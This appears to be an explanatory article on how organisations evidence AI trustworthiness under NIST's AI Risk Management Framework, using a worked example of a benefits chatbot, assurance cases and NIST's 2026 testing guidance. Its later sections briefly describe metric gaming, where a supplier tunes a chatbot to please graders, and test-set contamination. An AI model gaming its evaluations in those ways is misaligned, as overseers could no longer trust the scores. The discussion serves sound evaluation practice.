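# Showing that an AI system is trustworthy: evidence, testing and measured behaviour under risk management frameworks

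## What it means to demonstrate that an AI system is trustworthy

A risk management framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published method for identifying the harms an AI system could do, measuring them and deciding how to handle them. The main US example is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST published it in January 2023 for voluntary use and arranged it under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage (NIST, 2023). An organisation that adopts the framework should be able to demonstrate that its system is trustworthy, with evidence that someone else could examine.

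An order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order kept the existing legal definition and exempted older rules, contracts and grants. Both terms are still in use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found them side by side on agency websites in December, and NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* page now mentions evaluations of "thousands of SI systems".

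### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. The two can easily differ, because people may rely on a fluent chatbot that is often wrong and ignore a clumsy one that is nearly always right. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders include the people a system affects as well as those who buy or run it.

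The most important part of the ISO/IEC definition here is that trustworthiness must be verifiable, which a note explains includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. A system that behaves well does not meet the definition if nobody outside the company can check its behaviour. Another note extends the term to services, data and whole organisations, so it helps to ask exactly what a claim of trustworthiness covers, since a well-run company can still sell a bad product.

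What people expect of a system depends on what it is for. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of the AI RMF that deals with the concept, lists seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so over time.
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades safely and recovers.
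- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it guards people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting what others can observe or infer about them.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users look for harmful bias in the data, the computation and the human judgements around it, and reduce what they find.

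NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other six characteristics of trustworthiness, since a system that gives wrong answers is not useful even if it is secure and transparent. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may lower accuracy when data are sparse, and NIST leaves the choice between privacy and accuracy to the people who know the setting. NIST says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but adds that all seven rarely apply in every setting.

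A claim that an AI system is trustworthy is too vague to test unless it names the system, its task and the setting in which it operates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act physically, ties every such claim to a particular configuration, task, environment and body of evidence. The survey concerns machines that can injure people, but the point also applies to software that only produces text.

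### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST uses the abbreviation TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the activities that produce evidence about a system. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, distinguishes between the four terms, which people often use interchangeably.

Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining whether, or how far, a system meets stated criteria, using a method the evaluator has defined and documented. An evaluation can consist of user interviews or a comparison of several vendors' products. A test is an evaluation method that uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure one or more characteristics, such as the number of correct answers a system gives to a fixed set of questions.

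Verification is an evaluation that checks whether a system meets its written specification. Validation is an evaluation that confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. An engineer can verify a system with little more than the specification, but NIST points out that validating it also requires knowing who will use it, for what and in which setting.

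Suppose a city's benefits office orders a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. The specification requires it to reply within five seconds, cite the paragraph of the rules it relies on, and correctly answer at least 95% of 500 questions written by the office's lawyers. When the supplier runs the 500 questions, the chatbot gets 485 (97%) right, gives a citation every time and always replies within five seconds, so it passes verification.

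The office then takes 200 messages that claimants sent last winter, feeds them to the chatbot and asks its caseworkers to grade the replies. Claimants write things like "my son moved back in, do I lose it?" They leave out facts that a lawyer would include, and the chatbot answers without asking for them. Only 142 of the replies, or 71%, are right. Validation fails, although the supplier met the specification and nobody misreported a result, because the lawyers wrote their questions in the terms the rules use and the office wanted the chatbot for people who don't know those terms.

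These definitions are not final. The first question for reviewers in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft evaluation method that NIST published in August 2026, is how to define the four terms. A company that says it "validated" a model may therefore mean anything from a scored question set to a study with real users, and readers have to find out which.

### From a test result to evidence for a claim

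The 97% in the chatbot example was accurate and misled only when someone took it to be about claimants. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), test results support a claim about a system in use only to the extent that the particular version, conditions, samples and measures in the test each match what happens in use, and someone has to argue that they do.

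The supplier's graders checked whether each answer agreed with the rules, but the office wanted claimants to learn what they could claim. A reply may quote the right paragraph of the rules and still not help a tenant understand this. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts as "Are we measuring what we claim to measure?" *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring model that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer would be wrong to read a low score as a lack of diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. The model may predict departures very well without measuring diligence at all.

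Mukundan and colleagues use probability to show why a larger test of the same kind does not solve this problem. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything the employer has recorded, and q(z | o) a rule linking those records to a hidden trait z, such as diligence. Unless other knowledge restricts the rule, every choice of q gives a joint distribution p(o)q(z | o) that fits the records equally well. The employer therefore cannot identify the true rule from the records alone, however many there are. It needs a different kind of evidence, or an assumption about the link that it can defend.

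The version matters because AI products change after testing. If the chatbot runs on another company's language model and that company replaces the model in May, a test from March describes a product that no longer exists. The problem is worse for AI agents, which use software tools to pursue goals over many steps. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that keeps a memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. NIST likewise describes evaluation results as time-bound.

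External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, places and periods, and the chatbot failed on this. The AI RMF calls for accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, but any quirk of the dataset then appears in both parts, and a model can score well by exploiting it. A related fault is leakage. If the lawyers' 500 questions had been in the material the supplier used to tune the chatbot, the score would partly reflect recall. Checking for such faults is part of what Mukundan and colleagues call internal validity, which is whether a study supports its conclusion even within its own setting.

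The step is still possible. The same paper gives the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors have a clinical definition of the disease, its signs are visible in the photographs, and the software agreed closely with ophthalmologists' judgments. This evidence supports the claim that the software can detect the disease in such images. A clinic would need further evidence, from its own patients and workflow, to support the separate claim that it should let the software guide referrals.

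Richard and colleagues are most worried about organisations that have a claim and a stack of results but no sound argument connecting them, because to an outsider this looks like assurance. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions about the system under test that established methods rely on, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. Because they studied documented methods and did not count failures in the field, their evidence shows where the reasoning could fail but not how often it does.

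### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a document that sets this reasoning out, so that a reader can follow it from the claim down to the data. Safety engineers have used them for decades, and speak of a safety case when the top claim is about safety, as with the one Waymo maintains for its driverless cars. A basic case has five parts:

- The claim is what the organisation wants others to accept.
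- The context fixes the terms: which system, which users, which setting.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by breaking it into smaller claims.
- The assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted.
- The evidence is the test results, records and observations at the bottom.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) built an assurance case for a simulation of UK airspace in which developers train AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the simulation has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", and before arguing for it they define, as context, the airspace, "sufficient" and "intended uses". They do not yet assert that the claim is true. At this stage the case sets out the evidence they still have to gather and the thresholds it must reach, which is a good reason to write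 one early.

For the benefits chatbot, suppose the supplier has reworked it so that it asks for missing facts. A very small case might run:

- Claim: the chatbot correctly answers at least nine in ten of the housing benefit questions that claimants send.
- Context: version 2, the rules in force since April, questions in English through the office's website, with staff still deciding every claim.
- Argument: past messages from claimants are the closest stand-in for future ones, and caseworkers who apply the rules daily can recognise a correct answer, so the share they mark correct is a fair estimate of the share correct in use.
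- Assumptions: next year's questions will resemble last year's, and the supplier will not change the underlying model without a new test.
- Evidence: caseworkers graded replies to 400 randomly chosen messages that the supplier had never seen, and marked 380 correct.

That is 95%, and with a sample of this size the true rate probably lies between about 92% and 97%, which meets the requirement. Because the case states its context, a critic can see what to question, such as whether claimants who write in other languages get answers of the same quality. The context excludes those claimants, so the case provides no evidence about the answers they get.

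The claim also leaves out how serious the 20 wrong answers were. One may have misstated an office's opening hours, and another may have told a family that it had no right to claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a high average can conceal rare but severe failures. Even if none of the 400 replies had been seriously harmful, the test could only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of serious harm above roughly 0.75%. At 10,000 questions a month, that could still mean about 75 harmful answers. The office would need a separate claim about serious errors, supported by a test that is much larger or better targeted at them.

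The parts of a case for trusting an AI system rarely come from one team. The model's developer publishes one set of results, the supplier publishes another, and the buyer combines them afterwards. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) addresses this situation and discusses an old principle from educational testing, that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. The principle assumes that the parts connect to form a single argument. If the developer measured general reading comprehension in one version of the model and the supplier measured response times in the next, both studies may be sound, but their results still do not connect in this way.

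### Process, behaviour and outcomes

The word "evidence" covers three things that organisations often present together.

Process evidence, such as a signed risk assessment, a training log or the minutes of a review meeting, shows that people followed a procedure. These records are useful because they show who was responsible for a decision and what that person knew at the time, but a claimant can learn little from them about whether the chatbot's next answer will be right.

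Behaviour evidence shows what the system does, in a test or in use. A test report counts, even though it is a document, if it records an observation of the system. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a safeguard exists from evidence that it works. Suppose the benefits office has a rule that staff review every answer the chatbot marks as uncertain. The written policy establishes that the safeguard exists. To show that it works, the office needs logs of the reviews and of the errors that reviewers caught. The paper also compares thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and judges them to be centred on documents and one-off reviews. Its ranking deserves some caution because it proposes a replacement and scores it on its own benchmark, but the distinction does not depend on the ranking.

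Outcome evidence shows what happened to people after deployment. For the chatbot, it would show whether more claimants received the money they were entitled to. Good behaviour does not guarantee this, because people might distrust correct answers and phone the office anyway, or one wrong answer in twenty might put off the families who most needed help. Mukundan and colleagues likewise argue that a model may forecast outcomes accurately even if using it to make decisions does not improve them.

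A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence of outcomes. The office could offer the chatbot to a random half of its website's visitors and compare how many in each half file a correct claim. Because chance alone decided who got the offer, a difference too large to be due to chance would be the effect of offering the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* limits the conclusion to the people, tasks, organisation and version in the trial, so another city would need an argument that the result applies there before relying on it.

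Outcome evidence is available only after people start using the system. When the office decides whether to launch, it can have complete process records and thorough tests but no evidence yet of how the chatbot affects people's lives. It can launch to a few hundred claimants first and track what happens to them, which puts those claimants at some risk, or it can launch to everyone and learn about problems from complaints.

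## The NIST framework and the evidence it asks for

The benefits office in the chatbot example had to work out for itself which tests to run and which records to keep. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) can help with both. It divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each describes in a sentence or two something that should be true of an organisation that manages its AI risks well. These descriptions are general because the framework covers every industry and every kind of AI. An organisation may select the ones that suit it, as NIST does not intend them as a checklist.

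### How the four functions fit together

Govern covers the organisation's policies, training, dealings with suppliers and accountability for decisions. The benefits office, for example, would name a manager who can switch the chatbot off. Under Map, the office identifies who will use the system, what they will use it for and what could go wrong. At this stage, the office should find out that claimants leave facts out of their questions. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, which risks to reduce first and what to do when something fails.

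Govern applies across the other three functions. Once it is in place, NIST expects most organisations to start with Map, continue to Measure or Manage, and then repeat the process. Suppose complaints show that claimants have started asking the chatbot about council tax, which nobody had planned for. The office would have to return to Map, describe the new use and then test it. Mistakes in Map affect all the later work, because the office won't design tests for risks it hasn't identified.

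The Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework, suggests actions for each subcategory and lists questions for an organisation to answer in its records. Most of the practical advice on evidence is in the Playbook's chapter *Measure*.

Most of the subcategories about evidence use the word "documented", and only Measure 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6 use "demonstrated". Under Measure 2.11, for instance, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. If the office found that its chatbot gave disabled claimants worse answers and wrote this down, it would have done what Measure 2.11 describes, and the decision about what to do next would fall under Manage. Measure 2.5 is stricter because it calls for a demonstration that the system is valid, so documenting that the system is invalid would not be enough.

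### Planning the tests

Under Map 2.3, the organisation documents how it will design its experiments, whether its data are representative and suitable, and how it will check that its measures capture what they are supposed to. For the chatbot, the office would write down what counts as a correct reply, where the test messages come from and who will grade the replies. If the office had done this at the start, it would have had to justify using questions written by lawyers to represent those written by claimants.

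A plan like this is most useful when it is written before the results are known, because people who have already seen a score can choose a definition of "correct" that makes it look better. But Map 2.3 sets no deadline, and NIST allows organisations to carry out the functions in any order, so it is worth checking whether a plan is dated before the results.

Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses its measurements, starting with the most significant risks, and documents the risks or trustworthiness characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The office cannot easily measure how many families gave up on a claim after a discouraging answer, because many never contact it again. It could measure the quality of replies in Polish or Urdu, but may decide not to pay for graders. An outsider would want to know which gaps were choices, so NIST suggests giving a reason for each one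 and recording the metrics that the organisation considered and rejected.

This list of gaps may be the most useful page in the file, because test reports seldom highlight what they leave out. The list alone should not reassure or alarm anyone, because, as NIST points out, being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or independent assessors. A company can therefore rely entirely on those internal experts, who may be competent but have the same employer as the developers and often work to the same launch date. NIST's Playbook goes further, suggesting checks on whether assessors have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether the testing process gives people any incentive to find problems. The subcategory also provides for consulting users, outside experts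 and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides how much consultation it needs.

### Evidence about the system

In Measure 2.1, NIST asks the organisation to document its test sets, its metrics and the details of its testing tools, which lets someone else repeat the test or at least see what it consisted of. A score of 95% means little if nobody knows which 400 messages the graders saw or which version of the chatbot replied to them. NIST recommends established formats such as model cards and datasheets, which are short standard descriptions of models and datasets. In July 2026 it issued its own draft templates for public documentation of both.

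Under Measure 2.3, the organisation measures the system's performance, quantitatively or qualitatively, and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The Playbook explains that ordinary test sets are not enough because they predict effects on people using only an approximation of how people will use the system. NIST suggests testing in conditions that have not been cleaned up for the test and recording how the test differed from real use. For the chatbot, this would mean keeping spelling mistakes in the test messages and having some claimants type on old phones. The organisation would also record that messages from last winter contain no questions about rules that changed in April.

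Evaluators have to judge how similar the test conditions and participants must be to those in deployment. Under Measure 2.2, evaluations involving human subjects should be representative of the relevant population. An office that recruited testers through its website would miss the claimants who find the website hardest to use, and a chatbot may be most likely to fail those same people.

Under Measure 2.4, the organisation continues testing after launch by monitoring the system's behaviour in production. Conditions can change from those in the original test, which engineers call drift. NIST recommends comparing figures from live use with the same figures from before launch, setting alerts for unusual inputs or outputs, and checking replies against the correct answers as these become available. In a benefits office, this last check may have to wait weeks, until a caseworker decides the claim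 and the office learns whether the chatbot was right about it.

Measure 2.5 reads, "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." The evidence should include the limits on how far the results generalise. Because the measure applies to the system "to be deployed", testing one version and launching another, a common shortcut, does not satisfy it.

The NIST Playbook suggests that a team could do this by defining the operating conditions under which the claim holds, reporting how much results vary (with confidence intervals, for example), and logging any use of the system outside those conditions. It also suggests documenting how the team will check construct, internal and external validity. If the chatbot's stated scope is limited to housing benefit, a question about a disability payment should trigger an action, such as warning the claimant or transferring them to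 a member of staff.

### Why "valid and reliable" comes first

NIST's diagram of the trustworthiness characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. "Accountable and transparent" is a tall box along the side because it relates to all of them.

Evidence for the other characteristics is of limited use if a system's answers are often wrong, which is why the framework treats validity and reliability as the base. Suppose the chatbot is wrong half the time for every group of claimants. A fairness test that compares error rates would show no difference between the groups, and the office could report an excellent result even though the chatbot is useless. An explanation of how the chatbot reached a wrong answer may help an engineer fix the chatbot, but it doesn't help a claimant who acts on that answer.

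Validity is not enough by itself, however. NIST considers both accurate but opaque systems and secure but unfair ones undesirable. Transparency is also not enough by itself, because a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but without it these faults are hard to detect.

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives consistent results, but engineers expect more of a reliable system. A chatbot that gave the same wrong answer every day would be consistent but not reliable in NIST's sense.

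The remaining characteristics take up Measure 2.6 to 2.12:

- Measure 2.6, safety: the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it meets something beyond its knowledge. NIST suggests recreating the conditions of past accidents and near misses.
- Measure 2.7, security and resilience: the organisation evaluates both. Suggested evidence includes red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, and the time they take to get past its protections.
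- Measure 2.8, transparency and accountability: the organisation examines the risks, such as claimants not knowing that they are talking to software.
- Measure 2.9, explanation: the organisation explains and validates the model and interprets its output in context.
- Measure 2.10, privacy: the organisation examines and documents the risk.
- Measure 2.11, fairness and bias: the organisation evaluates both and documents what it finds.
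- Measure 2.12, environmental impact: the organisation assesses the effects of training and running the model, for instance its use of energy and water.

Measure 2.13 calls for checking whether the metrics and testing processes themselves work. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify a metric, or come to rely on it for things it was never designed to measure. The office could start by checking its graders. Suppose two caseworkers independently grade the same 100 replies as right or wrong and disagree about 20. One of them must be wrong in each of those 20 cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The chatbot scored 95% against a requirement of 90%, but that five-point margin means little if the graders are wrong that often. The office would need clearer grading rules before it could use the score.

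### Trade-offs, risk tolerance and the decision to proceed

Collecting good evidence on one characteristic can weaken another. To monitor the chatbot under Measure 2.4, the office wants to keep claimants' messages and grade a sample of them. But the messages describe people's debts, illnesses and separations, so the office also wants to delete them quickly to protect privacy. It can test the effects of each option, and might find, for example, that deleting messages after seven days leaves too few to detect a drop in accuracy among claimants with disabilities.

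Such an analysis shows how large a trade-off is but cannot resolve it. NIST wants the organisation's choice to be transparent and justifiable. Measurement gives managers a record that they can base the choice on and that others can challenge.

The framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance. Organisations should follow the laws and sector rules that apply to them and, where none exist, "define reasonable risk tolerance". Under Map 1.5, they document their risk tolerance.

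The definition fits better when the organisation using the model bears the loss, as when a bank lends its own money on a faulty model's advice. When the benefits chatbot wrongly tells a family that it has no claim, the family loses money and the office may even save some, so the office's readiness to bear the risk is not a good guide to what is acceptable. NIST recognises that the remaining risk falls directly on users and communities, and in Manage 1.4 it asks for that risk to be documented for both buyers and end users. Documentation does not give them a say in how much risk is acceptable, however. NIST also concedes that the framework may not yet be ready for use in some contexts where the question of tolerance remains unresolved.

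The organisation should use all the evidence to decide, under Manage 1.1, whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. The Playbook's chapter on this function, NIST's *Manage*, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice, and notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. The framework's one firm instruction on stopping is that if severe harms are occurring, significant negative impacts are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently.

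The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, commented on the framework's second draft, dated August 2022. It asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy a system, including how to consider alternatives without AI, and on competing incentives such as the desire for profit. Under Manage 2.1 of the final text, organisations should take viable non-AI alternatives into account. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself provide the right incentives, and relies on commitment from senior management. This leaves the ACLU's concern about incentives largely unresolved, because senior managers often have the strongest reasons to launch a system.

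### A worked example

The table below applies the subcategories to the reworked chatbot, which answers questions in English about housing benefit while staff still decide every benefit claim. All the figures are invented. The last column, which is not part of NIST's scheme, gives a result, chosen in advance, that would make the office withdraw its claim about the chatbot. This shows whether the evidence could have counted against that claim.

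| Claim | Subcategory | Evidence to produce | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test measures whether claimants get correct information | Map 2.3 | A plan, dated before the test, that defines "correct" and gives the source of the messages | Graders passed replies that left claimants with a false idea of what they could claim |
| The office knows which risks it has not tested | Measure 1.1 | A list of untested risks, with a reason for each | A serious harm turns up that is on neither the list of tests nor the list of gaps |
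| People who did not build the chatbot checked it | Measure 1.3 | The graders' names and employers, and a note of who could overrule them | The supplier picked the messages or changed the grades |
| Another team could repeat the test | Measure 2.1 | The messages without personal details, the grading rules, and the chatbot's version and settings | A second team follows the record and gets a clearly different score |
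| At least nine in ten replies to claimants are correct | Measure 2.3 and 2.5 | Grades for randomly chosen messages that the supplier had never seen, with a margin of error and stated limits | The margin of error extends below 90%, or the supplier had used the messages for tuning |
| Accuracy holds up after launch | Measure 2.4 | Grades for 100 live replies a week, and a new test whenever the rules or the model change | The share of correct replies over a month falls below 90% |
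| Fewer than one reply in 1,000 could cause a serious loss | Measure 2.6 | Severity grades for about 3,000 replies, and a test with questions outside the chatbot's subject | Even one serious error among the 3,000, which would leave the claim without enough support |
| Nobody can use the chatbot to get another claimant's details | Measure 2.7 and 2.10 | A report from hired attackers on their methods, time and results | An attacker obtains one person's details |
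| Disabled claimants get equally good answers | Measure 2.11 | Separate accuracy figures, from a large enough sample of each group | The gap exceeds a limit that the office set beforehand |
| The grades are dependable | Measure 2.13 | Two caseworkers' independent grades for the same replies | They disagree often enough to change the result |
| The office should launch the chatbot | Manage 1.1 | A signed decision that compares it with the telephone line and a clearer web page | The web page helps as many people at less risk |

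The figure of 3,000 replies comes from the office's tolerance for serious errors. If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance that n randomly chosen replies contain none is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the office must test enough replies that a chatbot with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of making no serious errors. Solving 0.999^n ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ 2,995. With a tolerance of one in 100, 299 replies would be enough, so the office has to choose its tolerance before it can work out how many replies to test.

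The row on disabled claimants shows why one overall score cannot support several claims. Caseworkers marked 380 of the 400 replies correct, or 95%. Suppose 40 of the messages came from disabled claimants, and the chatbot answered 32 of those correctly, along with 348 of the other 360. The overall score then combines 80% for disabled claimants with nearly 97% for everyone else. With only 40 messages, the true rate for disabled claimants could be from about 65% to 90%, so the office would need a larger sample to say how serious the problem is. It already has enough evidence to withdraw the claim that the answers are equally good for disabled claimants. NIST recommends breaking results down by group in this way.

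### How strong the evidence has to be

The framework's main weakness is that it describes which records to keep but not how strong the evidence in them must be. For example, two benefits offices might each claim that their chatbot is right at least nine times in ten. One grades 30 replies and finds 29 correct. The other grades 3,000 and finds 2,900 correct. Both can report 97% accuracy and document their test sets, metrics and tools. But the first chatbot's true rate could be as low as 83%, so the test does not establish the claim. The second office's test does, because its chatbot's true rate is almost certainly between 96% and 98%.

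Measure 2.5 calls for the organisation to demonstrate validity but doesn't define what counts as a demonstration. The organisation also decides how similar the test conditions must be to those in deployment, how independent the assessors are and how much risk is acceptable. This freedom lets a careful company design tests that suit its product, but it also lets a careless one fill in a record for every subcategory, say truthfully that it follows the AI RMF, and still know very little about how its system behaves.

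The argument against fixed thresholds is that uses of AI differ too much. A 5% error rate would be excellent for software that recommends songs but terrible for software that checks drug doses. NIST describes acceptable risk as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific", and leaves both the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgment. A single threshold would be too strict for harmless products and too lax for dangerous ones. It might also encourage developers to aim only for the number, which is a real danger because metrics are easy to game.

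This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but NIST could ask for stronger evidence without setting one. It could ask every organisation to state its own threshold before testing, explain why the people at risk should accept it, and show that the test was large enough to detect a failure. NIST would not need to know anything about songs or drug doses to ask for this. Its Playbook already covers part of it by suggesting that organisations define acceptable limits for performance and report confidence intervals. But these suggestions are optional, as is the framework the Playbook accompanies, so a buyer who wants them followed would do better to write them into the contract.

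Thresholds could also come from profiles, which are versions of the framework for a particular industry or use. People in the same industry are more likely to agree on what a good test looks like. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile will point operators towards "specific risk management practices to consider". That will make the advice more concrete, but suggesting practices is still well short of requiring a particular strength of evidence. NIST covers test methods in separate guidance, including the draft TEVV-Athlon, and binding requirements come from other sources, such as the EU AI Act.

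### Whether the framework works, and its revision

NIST also claims that organisations that use the framework will build more trustworthy systems. In 2023 it promised to evaluate this claim with the AI community and to look for ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". It said it would share the results widely, and encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved how they handled risk.

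A separate NIST page, *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better processes, clearer policies, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing. The list does not include fewer system errors or fewer people harmed. Better processes may well lead to those outcomes, but an evaluation that only counted policies and training sessions would not show whether they had.

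Properly evaluating the framework's effect would be difficult because companies that adopt a voluntary framework are probably already more careful than others, so their systems might behave better even if the framework had no effect. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by following similar teams that adopted the framework at different times and having outsiders test their systems in the same way before and after adoption. They would also have to record how thoroughly each team applied the framework, since an organisation that picked five subcategories and one that worked through all 72 can both say they use it.

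NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the original text of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In August 2026 the notice still read, "A revised version is in progress." NIST will update the Playbook once the framework is complete. The September order on terminology does not seem to have changed the framework's title. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST edited the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

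Version 1.0 therefore remains the text to work from. NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and change the first number only for a major one. It would record either in a version table, which readers can use to check any announcement of a new edition. A formal review with input from the AI community is due by 2028.

The changes in the Action Plan would most directly affect Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Among the subcategories on evidence, Measure 2.12 seems the most likely to change, although it refers to environmental impact and sustainability and does not mention climate change by name. The Playbook's advice to assemble demographically diverse teams may also be removed. The plan gives no reason to change the requirements to document tests, measure performance in realistic conditions or demonstrate validity, though NIST may use the revision to change more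 than the White House asked for.

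## NIST's guidance on testing and its ARIA pilot

Organisations that follow the AI RMF have to choose their own tests. NIST gives advice on choosing tests, running them and judging the results in separate documents, most of them from 2026. It also tried out its ideas in a pilot called ARIA, testing seven applications itself.

### Designing an evaluation with TEVV-Athlon

TEVV-Athlon is a method for designing an evaluation to suit a particular organisation and system. NIST took comments on its draft, NIST AI 200-2, until 6 October 2026. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. For the benefits chatbot they might go like this:

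- Articulate and organize: the office states what it needs to find out, such as whether claimants get correct answers, and plans the evaluation around that.
- Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how, and builds the tests.
- Apply and measure: it runs the tests on the chatbot.
- Synthesize and interrogate: it puts the results together, asks what they support, and uses the answer to decide whether to launch.

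The finished assessment consists of what NIST calls Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The office might hold one Event in which caseworkers grade replies to old messages, and another in which claimants try the chatbot for ten minutes. Its Tools might include a grading form and a questionnaire. Both Events could supply data on a Block such as "the reply asks for missing facts", which is part of the wider concept of validity. Listing tests and concepts separately makes it easier to spot concepts that have one test or none.

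Marks, a governance and risk consultant, points out that NIST offers no standard list of tests that every system must pass. He sees this flexibility as part of the method's value, because he has seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. But if two suppliers each design their own TEVV-Athlon, each can favour Events that suit its product, and buyers will probably not be able to compare the results. To compare the products, a buyer would have to design one assessment and put both through it.

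Marks also reports that NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target. Suppose the office pays the chatbot's supplier a bonus for its score on the lawyers' 500 questions. The supplier notices that graders like replies that quote the rules at length, and adjusts the chatbot to quote more. The score rises from 97% to 99%, but claimants now have to find their answer in three paragraphs of regulations and understand less.

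*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of gaming from contamination, its term for the leakage of test questions into a model's training. Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination, but it would not have prevented the problem with the bonus, because the supplier only needed to know what the graders liked.

NIST's remedy, as Marks describes it, is to use several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. A trick that raises one score is less likely to raise the others. This protection weakens if managers combine the scores into one number and reward people for raising it.

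### The outline for a standard

NIST's definitions of testing, verification and validation come from its 2025 outline for an international standard on TEVV. NIST planned a high-level framework to help people design their own approach. It would not prescribe methods, because these are changing too quickly. A US committee, INCITS/AI, would have to propose the draft to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, which would then have to take it up. After that, NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor, so the final standard may differ a good deal from the outline.

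Some comments on the outline asked for more concrete help. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted sector-specific examples and advice on using methods that practitioners already know. It mentioned MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and SR 11-7, a guide to managing model risk in finance. TechNet argued that people are more likely to adopt a standard that builds on tools they already use. This seems right, although such examples would date faster than the rest of the text.

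In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the decision not to prescribe methods but raised a more basic objection, that the outline framed evaluation exclusively as TEVV. It asked for diverse evaluation teams and a way for communities to report problems. This matters most for harms that nobody has anticipated, because an evaluator cannot test for a harm until someone has written a criterion for it. Organisations often learn that they need a new criterion from the complaints of people affected.

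Hugging Face also wanted results in a standard format that people and machines can read. A task group in NIST's AI Consortium is working on templates for documenting TEVV, which may meet part of that request.

### Running and reporting a benchmark

NIST gives more specific advice on automated benchmarks, in which software puts a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model and scores the replies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft from January 2026, NIST AI 800-2, which covers how to define the objective and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. NIST considers benchmarks unable to meet every objective but useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

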